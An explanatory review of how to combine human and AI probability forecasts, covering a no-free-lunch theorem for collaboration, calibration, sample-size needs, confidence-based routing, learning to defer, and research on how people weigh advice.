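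Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every formula of this kind has such a weakness. They consider two or more calibrated forecasters who give probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. Each forecaster's verdict is "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. A collaboration strategy is a fixed formula that combines the probabilities into one verdict, and its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right.

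A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster in every setting where the forecasters are calibrated. This is a much lower standard than complementarity. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives one particular forecaster's verdict, except possibly when someone gives exactly 0% or 100%. If that forecaster gives exactly 50%, the strategy must always settle the tie the same way. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

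The proof takes any strategy that sometimes contradicts the doctor and sometimes contradicts the model, and constructs patients for whom it does worse than both. For averaging, the steps are:

1. Find a pair of numbers for which the strategy contradicts the doctor. If the doctor gives 60% and the model 20%, averaging gives "healthy".
2. Imagine three patients with this pair of numbers, all of them ill. The strategy is wrong about all three.
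3. Add two healthy patients whom the doctor can't tell apart from those three and so also puts at 60%. Three of the five are ill, so the doctor is calibrated. The model recognises the two as healthy and gives them 0%.
4. Add 12 healthy patients whom the model can't tell apart from the original three and so puts at 20%. Three of these 15 are ill, so the model is calibrated. The doctor gives the 12 a 0% chance.
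5. Count the correct verdicts among the 17 patients. The doctor has 15, the model has 14, and the strategy has at most 14.
6. Construct 17 more patients in the same way, from a pair for which the strategy contradicts the model. Now the model has 15, the doctor has 14, and the strategy again has at most 14.
7. Put the two groups together. The doctor and the model are each right about 29 of the 34 patients, and the strategy is right about 28 at most.

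Both sides remain calibrated after the last step, because if 60% of the patients given a 60% forecast are ill in each group, the same is true of the two groups together. The construction also works for other pairs of probabilities, with different numbers of patients. If the strategy's verdict is "ill" where it contradicts one side, the same construction works with ill and healthy swapped. Exact ties at 50% need a separate argument, which Peng and colleagues also give.

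### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that each formula fails in some setting, but not that such settings are common or that averaging usually fails.

Still, a formula can fail without any strange pattern. Consider again the 10,000 patients with lung nodules, 1,000 of whom had cancer. Neither the clinician nor the model ever gives a chance of cancer above 50%, so following either alone would mean operating on nobody, which is the right decision for 9,000 patients. Following the rule for independent evidence means operating on patients who get 30% from the clinician and 40% from the model. The clinician and the model can both be calibrated whether or not their evidence is independent. If it is independent, 450 patients have surgery, 324 of them with cancer, and the rule gives the right decision for 9,198 patients. If the clinician's forecast adds no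 information to the model's, 1,290 patients have surgery, only 516 of them with cancer, and the rule gives the right decision for 8,742.

The theorem is also limited to yes-or-no accuracy. Under the Brier score, a plain average is never worse than the worse of the two forecasters, as Peng and colleagues point out. The reason is that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Among the 100 patients, the doctor and the model each have a Brier score of 0.180, and their average has 0.168. So averaging improves the probabilities but makes the decisions worse. For the 30 ill patients, it replaces a mixture of 20% and 60% with 40% every time, which lowers the average squared error but never reaches the threshold for treatment.

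Simple averaging therefore gives some protection to a hospital that only wants an accurate probability, though the average can still be less accurate than the better forecaster. Averaging doesn't guarantee that protection when the hospital must act on the probability.

The theorem also doesn't apply to random choice, because it covers only formulas that always give the same verdict for the same numbers. Tossing a coin for each patient to decide whether to follow the doctor or the model would, on average, give an accuracy midway between theirs. This method meets the definition of reliability, but nobody would recommend it, which shows that reliability is a weak requirement.

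Dropping the assumption that both forecasters are calibrated would not help either, because a formula would then have to handle miscalibrated forecasters as well as all the settings where it already fails.

### Certainty, independence and learning

The exception for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% leaves some room for collaboration. If a calibrated doctor gives 100%, every such patient is ill, whatever probability the model gives. But if the doctor gives 95% to 100 patients, about five are healthy, and those five could be exactly the ones to whom the model gives 30%. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one forecaster make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

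Meehl's broken-leg case comes close to an obvious mistake of this kind, but a gut estimate rarely reveals one. Someone who feels certain but can't say why may well be wrong, and a track record can't easily rule that out. Even a doctor who has claimed certainty 300 times without an error could still be wrong about 1% of the time.

Other methods of combining forecasts do come with guarantees, which Peng and colleagues trace to either independence or learning. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 relies on independence. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. But a hospital can't guarantee that a doctor's mistakes will be unrelated to a model's.

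Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about learning from a joint track record, which shows how often the doctor is right when the model disagrees. Methods that learn whether the doctor or the model should decide each case depend on the same kind of data. A formula fitted to a hospital's record is also fixed, but the hospital has chosen it for its own patients and doesn't need it to work in every possible setting.

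A third approach is to assume more about how the errors behave. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives exact conditions under which a team can be more accurate than either member. It proves that no way of combining the members' judgments can achieve this if the correlation between their errors is above a critical value. A hospital would still need joint data to find out whether its own team's error correlation was above that value.

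### Calibration given the other side's number

The doctor's 60% is correct on average for the 25 patients who receive it, but it is wrong for every one of them once we also know the model's number. The true chance is 100% if the model gave 20%, and zero if the model gave 60%. Calibration describes one forecaster's numbers averaged over whatever the other forecaster gives, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

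A stricter condition, called cross-calibration, rules this out. A forecaster is cross-calibrated if, for every pair of numbers the two forecasters give, the outcome rate matches that forecaster's number. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a test of this by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which sorts both forecasts into bands and checks the outcome rate for each pair of bands. If the model passed such a test against the doctor, the hospital could use the model's number alone, because the doctor's number would add nothing. If neither passes, the hospital needs a combined number that matches the outcome rate for each pair of bands.

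Checking every pair of forecasts takes a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who always chose the correct band out of five, alongside a less informed one. The perfect forecaster passed the test 11% of the time with 10,000 cases, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million. The test is unusually harsh because one rare pair with an unlucky outcome rate is enough to fail it, whereas a hospital can accept some error in pairs that hardly ever occur.

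Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, propose a weaker condition. They assume that a sensible decision-maker never becomes less willing to treat as either number rises. Among the 100 patients, no such policy can be right more than 90 times, because when the doctor gives 60%, the risk falls from 100% to zero as the model's number rises from 20% to 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such settings exist even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's higher ratings do go with higher risk. A sensible decision-maker can follow the best policy if the model is "aligned" with the human, meaning that the true risk never falls when one number rises and the other doesn't fall.

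One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means being calibrated within each of several groups at once. Here the groups are the patients whom the doctor rates as low, medium or high risk. The doctor has to rate the patient first, and the software then adjusts the model's probability using the doctor and model's joint track record on past patients with the same rating.

Some experimental evidence suggests that alignment matters. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game in which players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw a perfectly calibrated probability from an AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards to show. When players' first guesses were poor, those in the better-aligned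 groups made the best final guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups had also seen different cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers chose the cards in the same way for all players and adjusted only the AI's probabilities, using data from 302 other people. This raised the rate of best guesses by about two percentage points, with only weak evidence of any gain where the first guess had been poor. The adjustment removed less than half of the largest misalignment.

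Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping patients. A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate is calibrated for one large group, while a perfect forecaster is calibrated for every distinguishable kind of patient. Ideally, a combined forecast would be calibrated for both the model's groups and the human's. They prove that combining a model's probability with a human's single verdict can preserve calibration for the model's groups but generally not for the human's, because a verdict leaves out how sure the human was. In their simulations, even the best possible formula, though perfectly calibrated for the model's groups, was off by 9 to 14 percentage points on average for the human's.

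To fix this, they suggest either making the model multicalibrated for the human's groups as well as its own, or asking the human for several separate predictions of the same case, which together show how sure the human is. A hospital avoids much of the problem if it records the doctor's probability from the start and the doctor gives different probabilities to patients in different groups.

### How many past cases a formula needs

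A regression on the two sides' log odds needs far less data than a check of every pair, because it estimates only two coefficients and a constant. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, tested two standard formulas for the number of cases by simulation. One aims to keep a regression from exaggerating risk differences by more than about 10% in new patients. The number it gives is proportional to the number of inputs, so we can scale their figures for 12 inputs down to two. The other sets a limit on how far the estimated risks are from the true ones on average. At the lung clinic's base rate of 10%, they give roughly the following:

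| Aim | Past cases | Expected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exaggeration, AUROC 0.75 | 230 | 23 |
| Limit exaggeration, AUROC 0.85 | 160 | 16 |
| Average error of two percentage points | 330 | 33 |
| Average error of one percentage point | 1,200 | 120 |

The figure of 160 includes the extra 50% that Pavlou and colleagues found necessary when discrimination is this good, so a few hundred cases are a reasonable minimum for the lung clinic.

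That may not be enough for the patients on whom the doctor and the model disagree most. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts foot ulcers from three yes-or-no facts, with a base rate of 5.9%. The usual minimum sample is 453 people, 27 of them with ulcers. At that size, the estimate for the rarest combination of facts, which describes about 1% of people, could be anywhere from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every such range to ten percentage points would take 9,126 people. Sharp disagreements between a doctor and a model can be just as rare, and the choice of formula matters most for those patients.

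But precision matters only near the threshold for action. Riley and colleagues judge that 453 people are enough if doctors give preventive treatment above a 6% risk, since the patient whose risk is between 28% and 70% would get it anyway. For a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224 people.

The regression must also be able to represent the pattern in the record. Fitted to the 100 patients, a regression that simply adds the contributions of the doctor and the model gives a 46% risk when the two disagree and 82% when both give 60%. It is right for only 60 of the patients, no better than averaging, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. Adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of the doctor's number depend on the model's, would make it right for all 100. But the hospital would then have to estimate another coefficient, and the rare disagreements would matter even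 more. Before trusting the simpler formula, the hospital should at least compare its predictions with the outcomes of patients whom one side rated high and the other low.

A record takes longer to build when the outcome is rare. At a death rate of 1.4%, a record with 23 deaths needs about 1,600 operations. An anaesthetist who sees 500 patients a year would take more than three years to reach that number. Pooling records from several anaesthetists would be faster, but the formula would then give each of them the weight that suits the average anaesthetist in the group.

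## Choosing whom to follow case by case

A hospital without enough records to fit a formula could instead follow the doctor for some patients and the model for others. The simplest way to choose is to follow whichever is more confident. Confidence means the probability that the doctor or model gives to their own answer, so a doctor who puts the chance of a disease at 20% is answering "healthy" with 80% confidence.

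The rule needs no reasons from either side. People often judge each other's opinions this way, and *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* argues that confidence should have the most influence when arguments are hard to put into words, as with a gut estimate.

### Following the more confident of two people

Modern research on this rule began with pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed each pair two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the first or second display, and the two then discussed any disagreement. When both were about equally good at spotting the patch, their joint decisions were better than the better member's.

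The results fitted a model in which each person reports how strong their impression was relative to the noise in their own vision. When two people disagree, the stronger report wins, which amounts to following the more confident person. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

If the two members have sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.27. If they have sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair's is only 0.92, so the stronger member would do better alone. The pair outperforms its stronger member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the stronger member's. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding noise to one person's display. Most of the pairs below the threshold did worse than their stronger member.

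If both members could report each impression separately from its reliability, their joint sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that people instead communicate the ratio of the two. A strong impression from someone with poor eyesight can then sound like a moderate impression from someone with good eyesight.

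Two further experiments showed that confidence in each case mattered more than reputation. Pairs who could talk freely gained even without being told the correct answers, while pairs who could exchange only their answers gained nothing, even though they learned after every trial who had been right.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) removed the conversation. In his first study, 38 people did a version of the same task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them for the analysis and took the more confident person's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Before comparing ratings, he adjusted each person's to have the same mean and spread, so that a habitually confident person wouldn't win every disagreement, although the raw ratings gave the same pattern. The adjustment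 could matter much more for a doctor and a model, because without it a doctor who never goes above 80% would lose every disagreement with a model that never goes below 90%.

The rule failed badly on questions that mislead most people. Koriat used pairs of lines and shapes where most people picked the wrong one as longer or larger. On these, the more confident person was right 19.9% of the time and the less confident person 31.9%. Confidence seems to follow how popular an answer is, whether or not it is correct. When two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, for example, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. A model that learned from doctors' diagnoses might share their misconceptions. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016), in *Harnessing the wisdom*, compared selecting with averaging for repeated judgments by one person, and recommend averaging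 when it is unclear whether a question misleads most people.

Rare outcomes create another problem, because when both sides put a risk below 50%, the more confident side is always the one with the lower number. For the surgical patient, the rule selects the model's 2% over the anaesthetist's 8%. A hospital that followed the rule would therefore underestimate risk if the two sides were otherwise well calibrated. Selection also cannot turn two moderate warnings into a strong one. It gives the lung patient a 30% chance of cancer, whereas treating the two sides' evidence as independent and adding it gives 72%.

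### Calibration is not enough

The rule works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This property is called metacognitive sensitivity, and it is different from calibration. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right:

| Model | Confidence given | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 99% | 60 | 57 |
| B | 90% | 40 | 13 |

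Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never helps anyone decide when to follow it. Model B is badly overconfident, yet its answers at 99% confidence are far more reliable than those at 90%. The usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the AUROC of a model's confidence, calculated with right and wrong answers instead of ill and healthy patients. Model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 0.86.

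A doctor who is right 65% of the time on any of these questions can do no better with model A than to follow it every time and get 70 right. With model B, the doctor can follow the 60 answers with a stated confidence of 99% and answer the other 40 alone, getting 57 + 26 = 83 right. But a doctor who follows model B whenever its stated confidence is above 65% will always follow it and get only 70 right.

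The hospital can fix model B by using past cases to replace 99% with 95% and 90% with 33%. It can't fix model A, just as it couldn't fix the forecaster who gave every surgical patient the base rate. A doctor with metacognitive sensitivity could still make good use of model A. If the doctor is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, and knows which are which, they can answer the first half and follow model A on the second. That gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers out of 100.

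Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out when a person should switch from their own answer to an AI's. They assume that the log odds of the AI's confidence follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ for right answers and a lower mean μ₀ for wrong ones, both with standard deviation σ. If the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability θ, the switch-point, in log odds, is

(μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [log odds of h − log odds of θ] × σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀).

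The switch-point is the level of AI confidence at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person. Above it, the person should take the AI's answer. If the two are equally accurate overall, the switch-point is halfway between the AI's average confidence when it is right and its average confidence when it is wrong. A more accurate AI has a lower switch-point, so the person should follow it more often.

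Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people who watched moving dots in four colours and chose the most common colour. They gave each person one of five artificial AIs. On each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. The table compares their final accuracy with the best that Li and Steyvers' formula allows for a person with a 55% chance of being right on every trial, since participants averaged 55% before advice.

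| AI's accuracy | AI's metacognitive AUROC | Best possible by the formula | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people, yet it helped them more than any of the first three AIs, each of which was right 66% of the time. This is because if a person can spot almost every mistake from the AI's confidence, they can accept its 55 right answers in 100 and try the other 45 themselves. At 55% accuracy, they would get about 25 of those right.

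The experiment shows that a less accurate AI can be the better partner, but an AUROC of 0.99 is extremely high. Li and Steyvers also tested 102 variants of older open language models on reading and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity. Buyers of real models may therefore rarely have to give up much of one to get the other. A person who is only guessing does best to choose the most accurate AI and follow it every time, whatever its sensitivity.

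### When the human's confidence drifts

The rule treats the two confidence levels as separate, but people's confidence can change when they work with an AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%, while the participants were right 64% of the time.

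During the middle stage, participants' confidence moved toward the AI's. The average gap narrowed by about 0.4 standard deviations and stayed narrower after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it meant becoming more overconfident.

This happened even though participants always recorded their own confidence before seeing the AI's for that case. If a hospital asks the doctor first, the model can't influence the doctor's number for that patient, but the model's numbers for earlier patients may already have shifted the doctor's sense of what 80% means. Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the drift, with no clear sign of it in the last stage.

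In one version of the experiment, the more confident side's answer automatically became the final decision. Participants with larger calibration errors had less accurate joint decisions (correlation −0.43), but this doesn't prove that the drift in confidence reduced accuracy. The experiment also had no group that never saw the AI, so practice may explain some of the rise in confidence, although some people who started above the AI's level became less confident.

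If everyone's confidence rose by the same amount, the hospital could correct for it using recent cases. But corrections based on records from before the hospital introduced the model would be out of date, and confidence may change more for some doctors than for others.

### Routing by a language model's confidence

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested confidence-based selection on a much wider range of questions. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual searches, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They collected answers from the language model GPT-5-mini and from 420 people, who were not experts but could search the internet.

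The researchers asked the model each question 20 times and took its most common answer. They measured its confidence by the average confidence it stated when it gave that answer, and separately by how consistent the 20 answers were. Stated confidence gave the better Brier score after recalibration, so they used it to choose between the model's answer and the majority answer of up to three people.

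The study fitted the confidence thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested several routing rules on the remaining 952. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. The best rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference that small, so it gives almost no evidence that routing beat the model.

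People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have produced a larger gain, reaching about 78% accuracy. But the model's low confidence was a poor guide to where people would do better. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 35.2% of the time, so these questions were hard for both. A useful routing rule has to find questions that the model is likely to get wrong and the person is likely to get right.

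The model's confidence contained some information. On 191 questions chosen because its confidence was low, it had a metacognitive AUROC of 0.80. Part of that score may come from separating difficult sets of questions from easier ones, since the model's accuracy varied greatly between sets. On 306 deception questions the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, although the model was right 77% of the time. Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures of confidence, and none did noticeably better. Recalibration can't help here for the same reason it can't help model A.

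Stronger models may judge their own answers better than GPT-5-mini did. But the 0.80 and the 0.50 both came from the same model, so a hospital can't assume that a model's confidence will be informative on one task because it was on another.

### Learning when to defer

A computer can also learn from a joint track record which cases to hand over to a human. The older approach, called abstention, lets a model decline a case when its confidence is low, regardless of who will take over. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced learning to defer, in which the decision also depends on how well the human is likely to do. In their tests with simulated decision-makers, learning to defer was more accurate than abstention at every rate of deferral.

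The method has two parts, a classifier that answers the question and a rejector that decides whether the human should answer instead. Training requires past cases with the model's inputs, the human's answer and the true outcome. For each case, the training loss counts the classifier's mistake if the system keeps the case and the human's mistake if it defers to the human. The loss can also include a fixed penalty for using the human's time. Without this penalty, the best rule is to defer when the human is more likely than the classifier to be right on such cases.

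A computer can't easily minimize the number of mistakes directly, because the count jumps when a case moves from one side to the other. It needs a smooth substitute that leads to the same rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag provided the first for questions with more than two answers, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treated "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, the system minimizes

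−log P(true answer) − log P(defer),

but includes the second term only if the human was right.

Suppose that among lung scans of a certain kind, 70% of the nodules are benign and the clinician reads 80% of the scans correctly. After training, the system's outputs for "benign", "malignant" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 to 30 to 80, which gives probabilities of 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" is the highest, so the clinician decides. If the clinician were right only 60% of the time, "benign" would be the highest and the system would decide.

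Researchers have since extended the approach to several experts with different skills and costs, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes. A hospital could use it to choose between a junior doctor and a specialist.

The standard rejector uses only the model's inputs. It can learn that a clinician is usually good with a certain kind of scan, but it can't account for what the clinician has noticed about the current patient. If Professor Glotz's broken leg is not in the data, the system may decide the case without consulting the person who knows about it. Using only the model's inputs makes sense when the aim is to save the clinician's time. If the clinician has already given a number, the hospital would do better to include it in the rejector's inputs.

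### Patients who look the same to the model

Instead of asking who is more accurate overall, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, ask whether a human can distinguish between cases that no available model can. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of models and sort past cases into groups within which no model's forecast has more than a negligible relation to the outcome.
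2. Check whether the human's forecasts are related to the outcome within each group.
3. Where they are, fit a separate formula for that group that predicts the outcome from the human's forecast.

If the human's forecast adds nothing in a group, the formula gives it no weight. Alur and colleagues prove that otherwise the formula's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the set by at least four times the squared covariance between the human's forecast and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for imperfect sorting. This holds because a straight-line fit reduces squared error by the squared covariance divided by the forecast's variance, and a forecast between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4.

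They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms and three radiologists to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Across all patients, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 patients, nearly 30%, as positive, and the radiologists correctly recognised some of these as negative. Among these 148, the first radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the positive cases and 42.9% of the negative ones.

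These rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The algorithms were right about 106 patients, and the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. The radiologists had information that the algorithms lacked, but following them for the whole group would hardly have increased the number of correct verdicts. Their advantage looks larger in the results of Alur and colleagues, who used a measure that gives no credit for answering "yes" for every patient.

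The radiologist's verdict is more useful as evidence within the group. Without it, each patient in the group has a 72% chance of atelectasis. A "yes" from the first radiologist raises that to 79%, and a "no" lowers it to 49%. These probabilities have a Brier score of 0.187, compared with 0.203 for giving everyone 72%. So a good way to use the radiologist here is to select the group first and then combine the evidence.

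This study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the true answer, so some of the human advantage may reflect habits that radiologists share. But the three radiologists saw only the X-rays, and a doctor who could examine the patient might add more.

### Which cases to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a designer who can let an AI decide some cases and send the rest to people, with or without the AI's probability. There are too many possible designs to test them all, so they measure one function, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x.

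The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate a case when this is higher than V(x). If people who see a probability of 95% are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide, because it would be right 95% of the time alone. If people who see 60% are right 70% of the time, they should decide, because the AI would be right only 60% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic, meaning that the designer needs no other fact about how people think. A designer who knows V and how often the AI gives each probability can predict the accuracy of any design. This requires people's accuracy to depend only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or what happens to the other cases.

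The designer can also use the function to decide whether to hide information. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 50% to half of a group of cases and 90% to the other half. The designer can show people the probability for each case or tell them only that the average is 70%. Showing each probability is better if the average of V(50%) and V(90%) is higher than V(70%).

The researchers measured V in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People gave too little weight to the AI's confident forecasts, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's probability. Leaving out the probability made almost no difference, because an uncertain forecast contained little information.

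In a second round, the researchers tested five designs, and their predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. They also estimated the best possible classifier that uses both the AI's probability and people's own numerical assessments, and found it only negligibly more accurate than the best sorting design. In this task, choosing whom to follow therefore gave nearly all the benefit that pooling could have.

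Sorting may become less valuable as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's forecasts with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and estimated that the best design would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. It would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o. The participants were ordinary internet users, so a specialist with private information could make a larger difference.

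### When people see only the leftover cases

A rule that looks good on past records can fail if people judge differently once the easy cases are gone. One reason is that the base rate changes. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, and software clears 700 of the 1,000, including one with cancer. Five of the remaining 300 have cancer, so the base rate has risen from 0.6% to 1.7%. If a radiologist's evidence is independent of the software's, a mammogram that used to justify an estimate of 10% now justifies 24%. A radiologist who still assumes the old base rate will underestimate the risk.

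Agarwal and colleagues build this response into their design. When people don't see the AI's probability for each case, they see the average probability for the cases sent to them, and V predicts their accuracy at that average. The accurate predictions in the second round suggest that this worked reasonably well for statements. The researchers also found that people put in less effort when the AI's probability was close to 0% or 100%, but this only slightly affected the quality of their information.

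The method is less certain to work when the human and the AI make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, they have the same information, and the human is most uncertain about the cases that the AI hands over. The correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones, but it could be much higher for a radiologist and a model that look at the same mammograms.

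The experiment was also short. Each person judged eight statements under each design, so the results can't show what happens to a radiologist who sees mostly difficult scans for a year. They might become more suspicious of every scan or gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

Sweden's MASAI trial used a milder form of sorting in breast screening. Software scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. With the new arrangement, radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. But they also saw the software's scores, so the result doesn't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of advice.

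A hospital that fully automates some cases should still send a random sample of them to its doctors. Otherwise its joint track record will stop growing for those patients, and it won't notice if a doctor could now improve on the model's answers. The sample would also keep some ordinary cases among the difficult ones that the doctors see.

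## How people weigh advice that comes without reasons

A hospital can decide which patients a doctor assesses and whether the doctor sees the model's probability, but the doctor decides how far to move their own estimate towards it. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades. In most of their experiments, people get a number without reasons from an adviser they never meet, much like a doctor who sees an unexplained probability.

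### The judge–advisor experiment

The usual method is the judge–advisor experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. One person, the judge, estimates something, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one, which may be the same as the first. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

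weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the anaesthetist starts at 8%, sees the model's 2% and settles on 6%, the weight is (6 − 8)/(2 − 8) = 0.33. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. Researchers often compare the weight with 0.5, because averaging is the best policy when two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

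*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. The adviser's description made the clearest difference. People moved 48% of the way when it suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor quality. They therefore treated an unknown adviser more like a poor adviser than a good one, which could be a problem for a model a hospital has just installed. The participants' age, sex and culture had no detectable effect.

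The average of 0.39 may be too high, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the literature. The weight also varied widely between experiments, with 0.16 in one on life expectancy and 0.71 in one on buying a car. When the adviser's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. A patient's risk of death may belong with the uncertain questions.

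The measure has drawbacks when the estimates are probabilities. An anaesthetist who moves from 8% to 5% has moved halfway to the model's 2% in percentage points, but only 35% of the way in log odds. The best answer may also lie outside the range between the two estimates. With a base rate of 1.4% and independent evidence, 8% and 2% combine to 11%. An anaesthetist who gave that answer would have a weight of advice of −0.5. Researchers usually change negative weights to zero, as Bailey and colleagues note, so they would record this anaesthetist as having ignored the model.

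### What an average weight can hide

Suppose ten doctors each start with an estimate of 8% and then see a model's estimate of 2%. Four stay at 8%, two adopt the model's 2%, and four move to 5%. Their average weight of advice is 0.4, although no doctor gave the model that weight.

Real judges also vary in how they use advice. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises four experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. In close to half of the cases, people either kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's. They averaged the two in about 20% of cases and used some other weighting in the rest.

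The mixture matters a great deal for accuracy. Suppose that the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, each with a mean squared error of 1, and that their errors are independent. A judge who always gives the advice a weight of w has a mean squared error of

w² + (1 − w)².

At a weight of 0.4 the error is 0.52, barely worse than the 0.50 from averaging. But if people behave like the ten doctors, six in ten use a single estimate and have an error of 1, four in ten average and have an error of 0.50, and the overall error is 0.80. Both groups have an average weight of 0.4, but the first gets 96% of the possible benefit and the second only 40%. Moderate discounting therefore loses very little accuracy if everyone does it, and most of the loss comes from people who pick one number and discard the other. These people lose less if they can tell which estimate is better in a particular case.

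### When averaging beats choosing

Larrick and Soll explained in 2006, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, why averaging works so well. Two estimates "bracket" the truth when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose an operation will take 100 minutes. If the surgeon estimates 90 and the model 120, they are off by 10 and 20 minutes, or 15 on average. The average of their estimates is 105, which is off by only 5. If the estimates are 110 and 120 instead, the errors are again 10 and 20, but the average is 115, which is off by 15. So the error of the averaged estimate equals the average error of the two sources when they err on the same side, and is smaller when they bracket the truth.

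Many participants in Larrick and Soll's experiments wrongly thought that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge. Fewer made this mistake when the estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, or when this was easier to notice.

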